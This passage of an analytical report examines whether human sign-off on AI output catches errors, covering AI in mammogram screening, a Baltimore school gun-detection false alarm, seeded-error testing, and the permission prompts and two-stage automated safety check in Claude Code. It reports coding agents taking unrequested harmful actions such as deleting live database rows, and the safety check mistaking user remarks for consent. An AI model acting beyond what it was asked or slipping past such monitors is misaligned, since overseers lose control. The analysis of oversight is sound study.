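Many readers go through several batches without a break, and the researchers later used the same data to study these longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in sensitivity over 200 women, a session that takes most readers more than two hours. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. In a country that screens two million women a year, that drop in the recall rate equals 28,400 fewer recalls.

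The most likely explanation is that readers become less willing to recall women as a session goes on, while remaining just as able to recognise cancer. English readers recall women so readily at the start of a session that the recalls they later drop include hardly any cancers. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancers found also fell by 5%. Norwegian readers may have started from a threshold at which becoming stricter means missing more cancers. This explanation is tentative because the two countries also screen different populations at different intervals.

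These results qualify the findings from laboratory studies of vigilance and from testers of Claude Code, who stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Mammogram readers are trained specialists who choose their own breaks, and an image stays on the screen until they have decided. They also know that each image comes from a real woman who may have cancer. An employer can't assume that hiring people and giving them a queue of AI output to approve will produce similar results.

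### AI as a second reader in Sweden and Germany

Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and most of it goes on mammograms that are plainly normal. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the ones that need only one reader. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the scores and the software's marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

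*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The group sizes come from *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* in The ASCO Post.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
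| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI did not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result was within that limit. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found the new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%. For a reduction that large, the software must have sent only a little over one examination in ten to a second reader.

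This is strong evidence that AI can replace most second readings without making screening worse. The false positive rate didn't rise here, although wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and that about 82 and 93 more, respectively, appeared before the next round. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Because random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of women with cancer, most of the extra 76 must be cancers that, without AI, would have been found at a later screen or not at all.

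Detecting a cancer helps a woman if it is dangerous and would otherwise have waited until the next screen, but harms her if it would never have troubled her. Both cases count as successes in the sensitivity figure. The types of interval cancer are somewhat encouraging, because the AI group had 43 that were not of the slowest-growing type, compared with 59 in the control group. The next round of screening should provide more evidence. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find.

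Germany's PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, was larger and closer to everyday practice, but not randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The software marked some mammograms as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to pass one it had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every examination. With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

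The radiologists in PRAIM decided for themselves when to use the AI viewer. If they tended to choose it for particular kinds of mammogram, or if the better readers liked it more, the groups read with and without it would have differed even if the software had no effect. The researchers adjusted for differences between readers and between examinations, but only for those they measured. The comparison also did not include interval cancers. PRAIM mostly adds evidence that the higher detection rate in MASAI can occur in routine use at many sites, but it does not show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding.

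### Overdiagnosis and the harm of false alarms

The most serious objection to breast screening is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. The result is correct, but the woman may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without benefiting. A better second test doesn't help, because a biopsy can show that a lump is cancer but can't reliably show what it would have done if left alone. Researchers can't identify which women were overdiagnosed. They can only estimate the number by comparing how many cancers are found in screened and unscreened groups over many years.

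In 2012, an independent British panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot made the best-known official estimate of the benefit and harm of breast screening. It calculated that for every 10,000 women invited to screening for 20 years from the age of 50, the programme prevents about 43 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnoses about 129 women, or three for each death prevented. The panel thought the programme worth continuing, provided that women receive clear information about the harm.

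Peter Gøtzsche and Karsten Juhl Jørgensen, in a 2013 review for the Cochrane Collaboration, estimated a much less favourable balance. For every 2,000 women invited to screening over ten years, they calculated that one will avoid dying of breast cancer, ten will have unnecessary treatment, and more than 200 will suffer significant distress from false alarms. The two estimates cover different periods, and the researchers behind them disagreed about which of the old trials to trust. Treatment has also improved since those trials, so finding a cancer early probably saves fewer lives than it once did.

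Programmes limit the harm from screening with quick appointments and caps on recalls and surgery. Wales doesn't routinely invite women over 70, because there is no evidence that screening them reduces deaths. Programmes also let each woman decide whether to be screened. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) acknowledges that some women will have treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them, and adds that "most people feel the benefits of breast screening outweigh the possible risks".

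That reply would be more persuasive with numbers. The same announcement presents a 16% rise in cancers found, to 19,291, as a success, without estimating how many were overdiagnosed. Much of the rise came from England screening 10% more women. Even so, the case for screening seems reasonable on the Marmot panel's figures and much weaker on Gøtzsche and Jørgensen's. Choosing between the two sets of figures depends on how many deaths screening prevents, which no measure of the readers' accuracy can establish.

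An AI system can have the same fault. Suppose the insurer's screen began to flag claims with a wrong date or a misspelt clinic, and investigators confirmed that each contained a false statement. The system's positive predictive value would rise, but the insurer would be no better protected against fraud.

### Conditions that many AI review queues lack

Breast screening programmes can measure how well their reviewers perform because a missed cancer usually grows until somebody notices it, and a registry records the diagnosis. By contrast, a customer who receives a wrong answer about a refund may accept it. A security flaw in AI-written code may stay hidden for years. When it is found, the organisation may not trace it to the person who approved the change, and many organisations keep no records that would let them do so.

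It also takes years to find out whether the reviewers were right. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. An AI system, like Chicago's list, may go through several versions in that time, while women's breasts change little.

Screening programmes have a fairly stable mix of cases, and they record the main things that change it, such as age and whether a woman has attended before. Fraudsters, unlike tumours, adapt to avoid detection, and customers ask an AI system new kinds of question once they discover what it can answer. When the mix of cases changes like this, a fall in the number of errors that reviewers find could mean better drafts, less careful reviewers or errors of a kind they haven't learned to recognise.

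The availability of a second test varies more from one queue to another. The insurer can ask a clinic whether a treatment took place, and the company can compare a refund in a draft with the customer's account. For a summary of a long legal dispute, the only better test may be for an expert to reread all the documents, which takes about as much work as writing the summary without AI. Reviewers in that position can't easily refer a vague suspicion for further testing, as a mammogram reader can, so they have to either do the work themselves or let the draft through.

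## Testing whether item-by-item sign-off means anything

The company that sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies a week can show an auditor 10,000 sign-offs, each with a name and a time. These prove that somebody pressed a button. To find out whether customers received fewer wrong answers as a result, the company has to check five conditions:

1. The reviewer has enough time to check the item properly.
2. The reviewer can see the information needed to judge it.
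3. The reviewer forms a judgment independently of the machine's.
4. A rejection actually stops the outcome.
5. Fewer errors get through than would have done without the review.

The fifth condition, that the review measurably removes errors, matters most. If it holds, the other four must hold well enough, but a review can appear to meet those four and still catch very little. The first four are still worth checking because a company can check them before launch and they help explain a bad result later.

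Dividing reviewers' hours by the number of items shows whether they had time to check each one, and Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds per claim, clearly did not. Whether reviewers had the information they needed is harder to judge, because a screen full of detail can still leave out what matters. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people in each, of an AI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. In the first study, participants could read a log of every step. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The log was the agent's own account of its work, so it could repeat the agent's mistakes. One participant, who was ordering food, believed from the log that the agent had put three items in the basket,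 which held only two.

The studies also show how easily people adopt the agent's judgment. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the last study, a new screen set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". A company can test whether its reviewers judge independently by giving the same items to two groups and hiding the AI's answer from one.

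### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Giving reviewers a reject button does not necessarily give them authority. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate, where the reviewer's decision changes what can happen next. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, encountered this difference in October 2025.

Baltimore County Public Schools uses software called Omnilert, which searches security-camera footage for guns. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and call the police only about those they validate. At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October, the system raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police department official had looked at the images and cancelled the alert.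 At 7:17 the principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

In *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, Simpson (2026) reports the students' account from their lawsuit. Eight officers, several with guns drawn, then ordered four Black teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Taki Allen, the 16-year-old in the alert, had been holding a bag of crisps.

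The reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived, but their decision blocked only the official route to the police. Other staff had also received the alert, "for awareness purposes" as the school system put it, and any of them could call the police.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the video, which on a phone can make the cancellation notice easy to miss. The inspector general could not verify that administrators were trained before the system went live, because nobody supplied attendance logs. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and holding training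 twice a year.

Most of these changes would make a cancellation easier to notice. Shortening the list of recipients goes further, because people who never receive an alert can't pass it on. None of these changes would stop a principal who sees what looks like a gun from calling the police, and few parents would want a rule against calling. The police would also have to check the alert's status before sending armed officers.

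Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the inspector general's figures, which show that Omnilert's own monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, staff would forward 400, and fewer than four would need the police. The students' lawyers describe this as a false positive rate above 99%, but some of the alerts that didn't require the police concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also exclude guns that the software missed. A student injured in a 2025 shooting at a Nashville school is suing Omnilert, alleging that it failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

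The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", because it considers objects and not race or gender. But a system can raise more false alarms about one group without using race as an input, and only a comparison of false alarm rates would show whether this one does. Allen's grandfather separately asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

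Any organisation can test its reviewers' authority before something goes wrong. The company with the AI drafts could reject a few harmless ones and check whether any reach a customer by any route.

### Seeded errors, blind second reviews and review times

The most direct way to measure what reviewers miss is to place known errors in the queue and count how many they catch, because their decisions alone can't show it. Each week the company could take 50 good drafts and change a refund amount or delete a condition in each, preferably copying mistakes that customers have complained about. Reviewers should know that the company seeds errors but not which drafts contain them. The company also needs a later step that holds back any seeded draft a reviewer approves.

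After eight weeks, reviewers would have seen 400 seeded errors. If they caught 176, their catch rate would be 44%, give or take about five percentage points. With ten reviewers, each would have seen only 40, and the margin on each person's catch rate would be about 15 points, too wide to rank them by.

Seeding also gives an estimate of the AI system's error rate. If reviewers catch 44% of the seeded errors and find 88 genuine ones in the same week, the drafts probably contained about 200 genuine errors (88 ÷ 0.44), and 112 of them went out. Software engineers have used this arithmetic since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones. If reviewers caught only 22% of the genuine errors, there were 400 of them, and the drafts were 96% right instead of 98%.

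Seeded errors can also make reviewers more alert by making errors more common. Seeding 50 wrong drafts a week would raise the share of wrong drafts only from 2% to 2.5%. But suppose the company wants to know how often reviewers notice another customer's address in a reply, an error that occurs about once a month. Seeding 50 examples a week would make it an everyday error, and people are much better at finding common errors than rare ones.

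A blind second review, in which the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's decision, can reveal errors that nobody thought to seed. Suppose two people separately check the same batch. One finds 44 errors, the other finds 50, and 22 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 22 of the second reviewer's 50, which suggests that the first reviewer catches 44% of errors. The true rate is probably lower, since both people tend to miss the errors that are hardest to see. The method also requires a lot of reading. These numbers imply about 100 errors in total, so at an error rate of 2% each reviewer would have had to read about 5,000 drafts.

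Logged review times are the easiest evidence to collect, and they are mainly useful for showing that no real review took place. Most people need about 50 seconds to read a 200-word reply, so someone who approves it after five seconds has not read it all. A long time proves less, because the reviewer may have been on the phone, and reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before clicking. It also helps to check whether reviewers spend longer on long or risky drafts, since someone who takes 15 seconds over every draft is probably not reading them.

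### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have seeded errors for decades by adding pictures of weapons from a library to X-rays of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. If a screener reports one, they see a message that the picture was artificial and check the bag again without it. If they clear the bag, they see a message that they missed it. Screeners don't know which bags are tests, so the airport can measure their catch rate under ordinary working conditions.

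Collecting enough results to assess one person takes time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 2% of images contained an inserted threat. A screener who sees five images a minute during four 20-minute sessions would see about eight inserted threats a day. The airport would need more than two working weeks to collect 100 results for that screener, and considerably longer to judge how well they find bombs in particular.

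Real bombs are so rare that most screeners never see one, so nearly every bomb they find comes from the library of test images. They may learn to recognise these images, especially if some look pasted in or appear often. The library also can't contain a weapon that nobody has thought of. The method tests only the decision about the image, whereas an undercover tester with a hidden weapon tests the whole checkpoint, including the search by hand. This may partly explain why screeners do so much worse in undercover tests. Screeners also learn from the constant feedback, so their catch rate may not apply to reviewers who get none.

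### Interpreting an override rate

Organisations that don't seed errors often quote an override rate instead. A low rate may mean that the machine is good or that nobody is checking. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and suggests that many users click through by reflex. The 97% doesn't establish this, though it may well be true. The table shows four ways users could reject 300 of 10,000 requests, which gives the same 97% approval rate.

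| Type of review | Dangerous requests | Dangerous, rejected | Harmless, rejected | Dangerous, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious, with rare dangers | 10 | 9 | 291 | 1 |
| Swamped by dangers | 1,200 | 300 | 0 | 900 |
| Random | 300 | 9 | 291 | 291 |

Approving 97% of requests is right when 3% are dangerous and users reject only those. The same approval rate is also reasonable for the cautious users if a needless rejection wastes only a few seconds. The swamped users never reject a harmless request, but they approve three quarters of the dangerous ones. The random users are a rubber stamp in the strict sense, because they reject dangerous and harmless requests at the same 3% rate.

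An override rate therefore sets only an upper limit on the catch rate. If a tenth of requests are dangerous, people who reject 3% of requests can catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If 3% or fewer are dangerous, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Most of Claude Code's requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so Anthropic's seeded test, in which testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, is better evidence of rubber-stamping. If those testers reject harmless commands about 3% of the time, as ordinary users do, they score about 0.11 on Peirce's measure, where random rejection scores zero and perfect review scores one.

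The 97% also leaves out requests that users no longer see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. The figure therefore probably excludes some of the people least interested in checking.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to object. Plans are easier to compare with what the user wanted, and there are fewer to read. But 39% isn't a catch rate either, because users may reject a sound plan when they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans they approve.

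### The net value of review

A review that catches errors can still cost more than it saves. Its net value is:

Net value = (errors caught × harm from each) − (correct items overturned × harm from each) − cost of reviewers' time

Suppose the company's reviewers cost $36 an hour and each needless rewrite costs $3. Reviewing 10,000 drafts a week for two minutes each costs $12,000. If 200 of those drafts are wrong, the table shows how much harm a wrong reply would have to do for the review to pay for itself.

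| Catch rate | Good drafts rejected | Errors caught | Cost of needless rewrites | Break-even harm per wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1% | 28 | $294 | $439 |
| 44% | 10% | 88 | $2,940 | $170 |
| 90% | 1% | 180 | $294 | $68 |

If a wrong reply does $60 of harm, even the best of these reviewers cost slightly more than they save. If it does $500 of harm, perhaps because the company has to honour a refund it promised by mistake, all of them save more than they cost. Reviewers who catch 90% are then worth about $78,000 a week, and those who catch 14% about $1,700. Reviewers who spend two minutes on each draft and approve everything lose the company $12,000. One person approving a draft every second would produce all 10,000 sign-offs in under three hours, for about $100.

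The insurer's flag queue gives a very different result, because most of the machine's flags are wrong. Each month the insurer's rushed reviewers clear about 9,490 honest claims and wrongly clear 180 fraudulent ones. If treating an honest customer as a fraudster does $200 of harm and paying a fraudulent claim costs $2,000, the review, which costs only $16,200 a month in reviewers' time, is worth about $1.5 million a month compared with rejecting every flagged claim automatically.

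The harm figures are usually guesses, and a company that counts only its own losses will undervalue harm to other people. Some harms, such as being handcuffed at gunpoint, have no market price. The break-even column is useful partly because managers don't have to put an exact figure on the harm. They only have to decide whether a wrong reply plausibly does more than $170 of harm.

### What the law asks

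European law requires human oversight of some AI systems without saying how many errors the human must catch. The EU's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

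These rules cover information and authority fairly well but address time only by implication. They explicitly require independent checks only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border control.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Even once they apply, they probably won't cover the insurer's fraud screen or the company's customer replies.

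It is also unclear how an inspector would check compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An inspector could use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseers about automation bias. Or the organisation could run experiments to see whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation whose reviewers catch 14% of errors could pass it. Langer and colleagues worry that experiments need a lot of expertise and may not carry over from one setting to another. The effort involved is a weaker objection for a busy queue, where 50 seeded drafts a week would take reviewers under two hours. It is a stronger objection for rare decisions or for questions of fairness, where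 people may not agree on what counts as an error.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber. Because the right covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, it gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process, whether or not that person does anything useful.

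In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. An override rate close to zero may therefore matter legally as a sign of who is really deciding, even though it can't show whether the decisions are right.

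Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change on 5 February 2026 from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". According to the legal publisher Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, published draft guidance in March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming in November. The regulator has reason to be specific, because many of the more than 30 employers it worked with relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

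### The dispute over oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and objected that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, and then to submit its case to public review.

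The first objection is too sweeping, although experiments on automation bias and the test with Claude Code support it. Safety staff in Baltimore County recognised a false alarm within two minutes, and second readers find cancers that first readers miss. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, helps explain why the results differ. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate.

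Defenders of sign-off also say that people on the spot have information the software lacks. A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of this. The county's software scores the risk to children that callers report to a hotline, and for a time it showed staff the wrong scores for some calls, much like a test with seeded errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other evidence, including what the caller had told them, which a reviewer who sees only the AI's draft lacks.

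Green's second objection is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected without the promise of oversight. But companies do use human review as a defence. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed at Kenwood, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it to people for review.

A second defence of sign-off is that it gives people somebody to appeal to. Appeals do correct mistakes, as the high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage suggests. But an appeal needs a second person to look at the case afresh, and an organisation can provide one whether or not somebody signed the original decision. The original signature helps mainly if the reviewer recorded their reasons.

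Accountability is probably the most popular defence of item-by-item sign-off. If every decision has a name on it, somebody has to answer for it, which may make that person more careful. But the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described "moral crumple zones", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

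The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car partly fits this description. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez did have some control, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

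The Kenwood students are suing the company, the county and the school board as well as individual school and police officials, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. The principal chose to report the alert, but she had looked at a display on which the cancellation was easy to miss.

Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only where a person has control. By that standard, a reviewer who has two minutes for a draft and can see the customer's account can fairly be held responsible for a wrong refund amount. If the reviewer can't see the account or has only five seconds, the manager who set up the queue should be held responsible.

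## Changing the review when sign-off fails the test

When reviewers miss most errors, changing what they review is likely to help more than telling them to be more careful, as managers often do. That instruction mainly makes reviewers reject more of everything, right or wrong. An organisation can send reviewers fewer or better-chosen items, ask them to judge plans or samples instead of every output, or decide not to use the system.

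### Capping the number of flags

If the insurer raises the threshold until the system flags only the 2,700 claims a month that its three reviewers can check properly, the reviewers will still see about 760 of the 900 frauds. Capping the number of flags this way takes almost no work to set up, and it suits a system whose scores rank items well.

In the bell-curve model, about one in 21 flags near the new threshold is a fraud. Checking another 21 would take three and a half hours and cost $126 at $36 an hour, while paying a fraudulent claim costs the insurer $2,000. Even checking all 8,190 flags below the cap would cost an average of about $350 per fraud found. The cap is therefore too tight, and the insurer should hire more reviewers and use the cap only until they arrive.

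A cap can fail unnoticed because, in a busy month, it pushes real frauds out of the queue while the queue stays the same length. The insurer therefore has to watch the threshold score as well as the backlog.

### Adding a second test

Breast screening programmes follow a cheap test with a better one before they consider surgery. The insurer could similarly have a second AI system read the documents behind each flagged claim. Suppose this system keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 95% of the false ones.

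| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage flags | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Second stage removes | 90 | 9,490 | 9,580 |
| Reviewers receive | 810 | 500 | 1,310 |

The same three reviewers now have about 20 minutes per flag instead of 2.5, and 62% of the flags they review are correct. The insurer misses 90 more frauds but spares 9,490 honest claims from review, or about 105 for each additional fraud missed.

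A proper check takes 10 minutes, so the reviewers also have time to check about 1,390 of the flags that the second stage removed. If they pick these at random, they should find about 13 frauds, which would let the insurer roughly estimate how many frauds the second stage removes.

The next table compares the options. As before, it assumes that reviewers with enough time confirm 95% of the frauds they see and wrongly confirm 1% of the honest claims. Net value is the fraud prevented, minus $200 for each honest customer accused and $36 for each hour of review. It leaves out the price of the second AI system.

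| Arrangement | Hours | Frauds caught | Honest customers accused | Net value at $2,000 a fraud | Net value at $500 a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rushed reviewers, all flags | 450 | 720 | 500 | $1.32m | $0.24m |
| Three reviewers, top 2,700 flags | 450 | 722 | 19 | $1.42m | $0.34m |
| Second stage, then 10 minutes a flag | 218 | 770 | 5 | $1.53m | $0.38m |
| Enough reviewers for all flags | 1,815 | 855 | 100 | $1.62m | $0.34m |

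The second stage beats the cap in both columns. But if a fraud costs more than about $900, the insurer does even better by hiring enough people to check every flag, because the second stage discards frauds that those people would have caught.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The second stage helps much less if both systems wrongly flag the same claims. Both might flag a claim for a rare but genuine treatment. In the table below, the second stage always keeps some of the false flags and removes 95% of the rest.

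| False flags that always fool both stages | Flags left | Minutes per flag | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,310 | 20.6 | 62% |
| 10% | 2,259 | 12.0 | 36% |
| 25% | 3,682 | 7.3 | 22% |
| 50% | 6,055 | 4.5 | 13% |

Once the share passes about 15%, the reviewers no longer have 10 minutes for each flag. A supplier who tested the second stage on ordinary honest claims can't say which row applies, so the insurer has to test it on honest claims that the first stage wrongly flagged.

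AI models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is especially true of accurate models and of models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Ten such judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones, by the usual formula of 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small gains from running one kind of AI judge after another.

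Choosing a model from another developer may help, but the evidence is limited. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model together found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

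### Anthropic's two-stage check

The insurer's second stage is invented, but its figures are close to those of a real one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the two-stage automated check in Claude Code. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model considers the action again, reasoning step by step.

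| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 89% of the correct alarms. It was able to remove false alarms even though it used the same model as the first stage, probably because many of them came from haste and deliberate caution, which careful reasoning can correct.

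The check was worse at judging consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger correctly but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, asking Claude to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

With 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it probably lacks the dangerous actions that are hardest to notice.

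The second stage lets more dangerous actions through, but it can be worth having because it reduces false alarms. A false alarm usually leads only to a retry, but Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Without the second stage, people doing long tasks would soon be approving commands by hand again, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic concedes that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who does review every action carefully.

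### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

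Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with the automated check. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automated ones. The automated check would look safer even though more harm happened under it. Automated sessions can run longer, which gives them more chances to trigger a flag, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of each kind its systems flagged.

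Users also chose their own mode, so the experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence for the automated check. In that experiment, people and the check judged the same commands.

### Sorting items by harm and reversibility

Most of Claude's actions skip the two-stage check. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can undo a bad change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar scheme with a middle tier, where the user is notified and has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

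This option works best when a few kinds of item account for most of the harm. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 10,000 weekly replies promise money or contain personal details. These replies contain 60 of the week's 200 errors, and each of those errors does $500 of harm. The other 140 errors are in routine replies and do $20 of harm each. Reviewing the 8,000 routine drafts costs $9,600 a week and could prevent at most $2,800 of harm. Reviewing the other 2,000 costs $2,400 and could prevent up to $30,000. The company could leave the routine drafts unreviewed and spend 10 minutes on each of the others, which would take the same 333 hours a week.

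Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that sorting can also make protection worse. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money.

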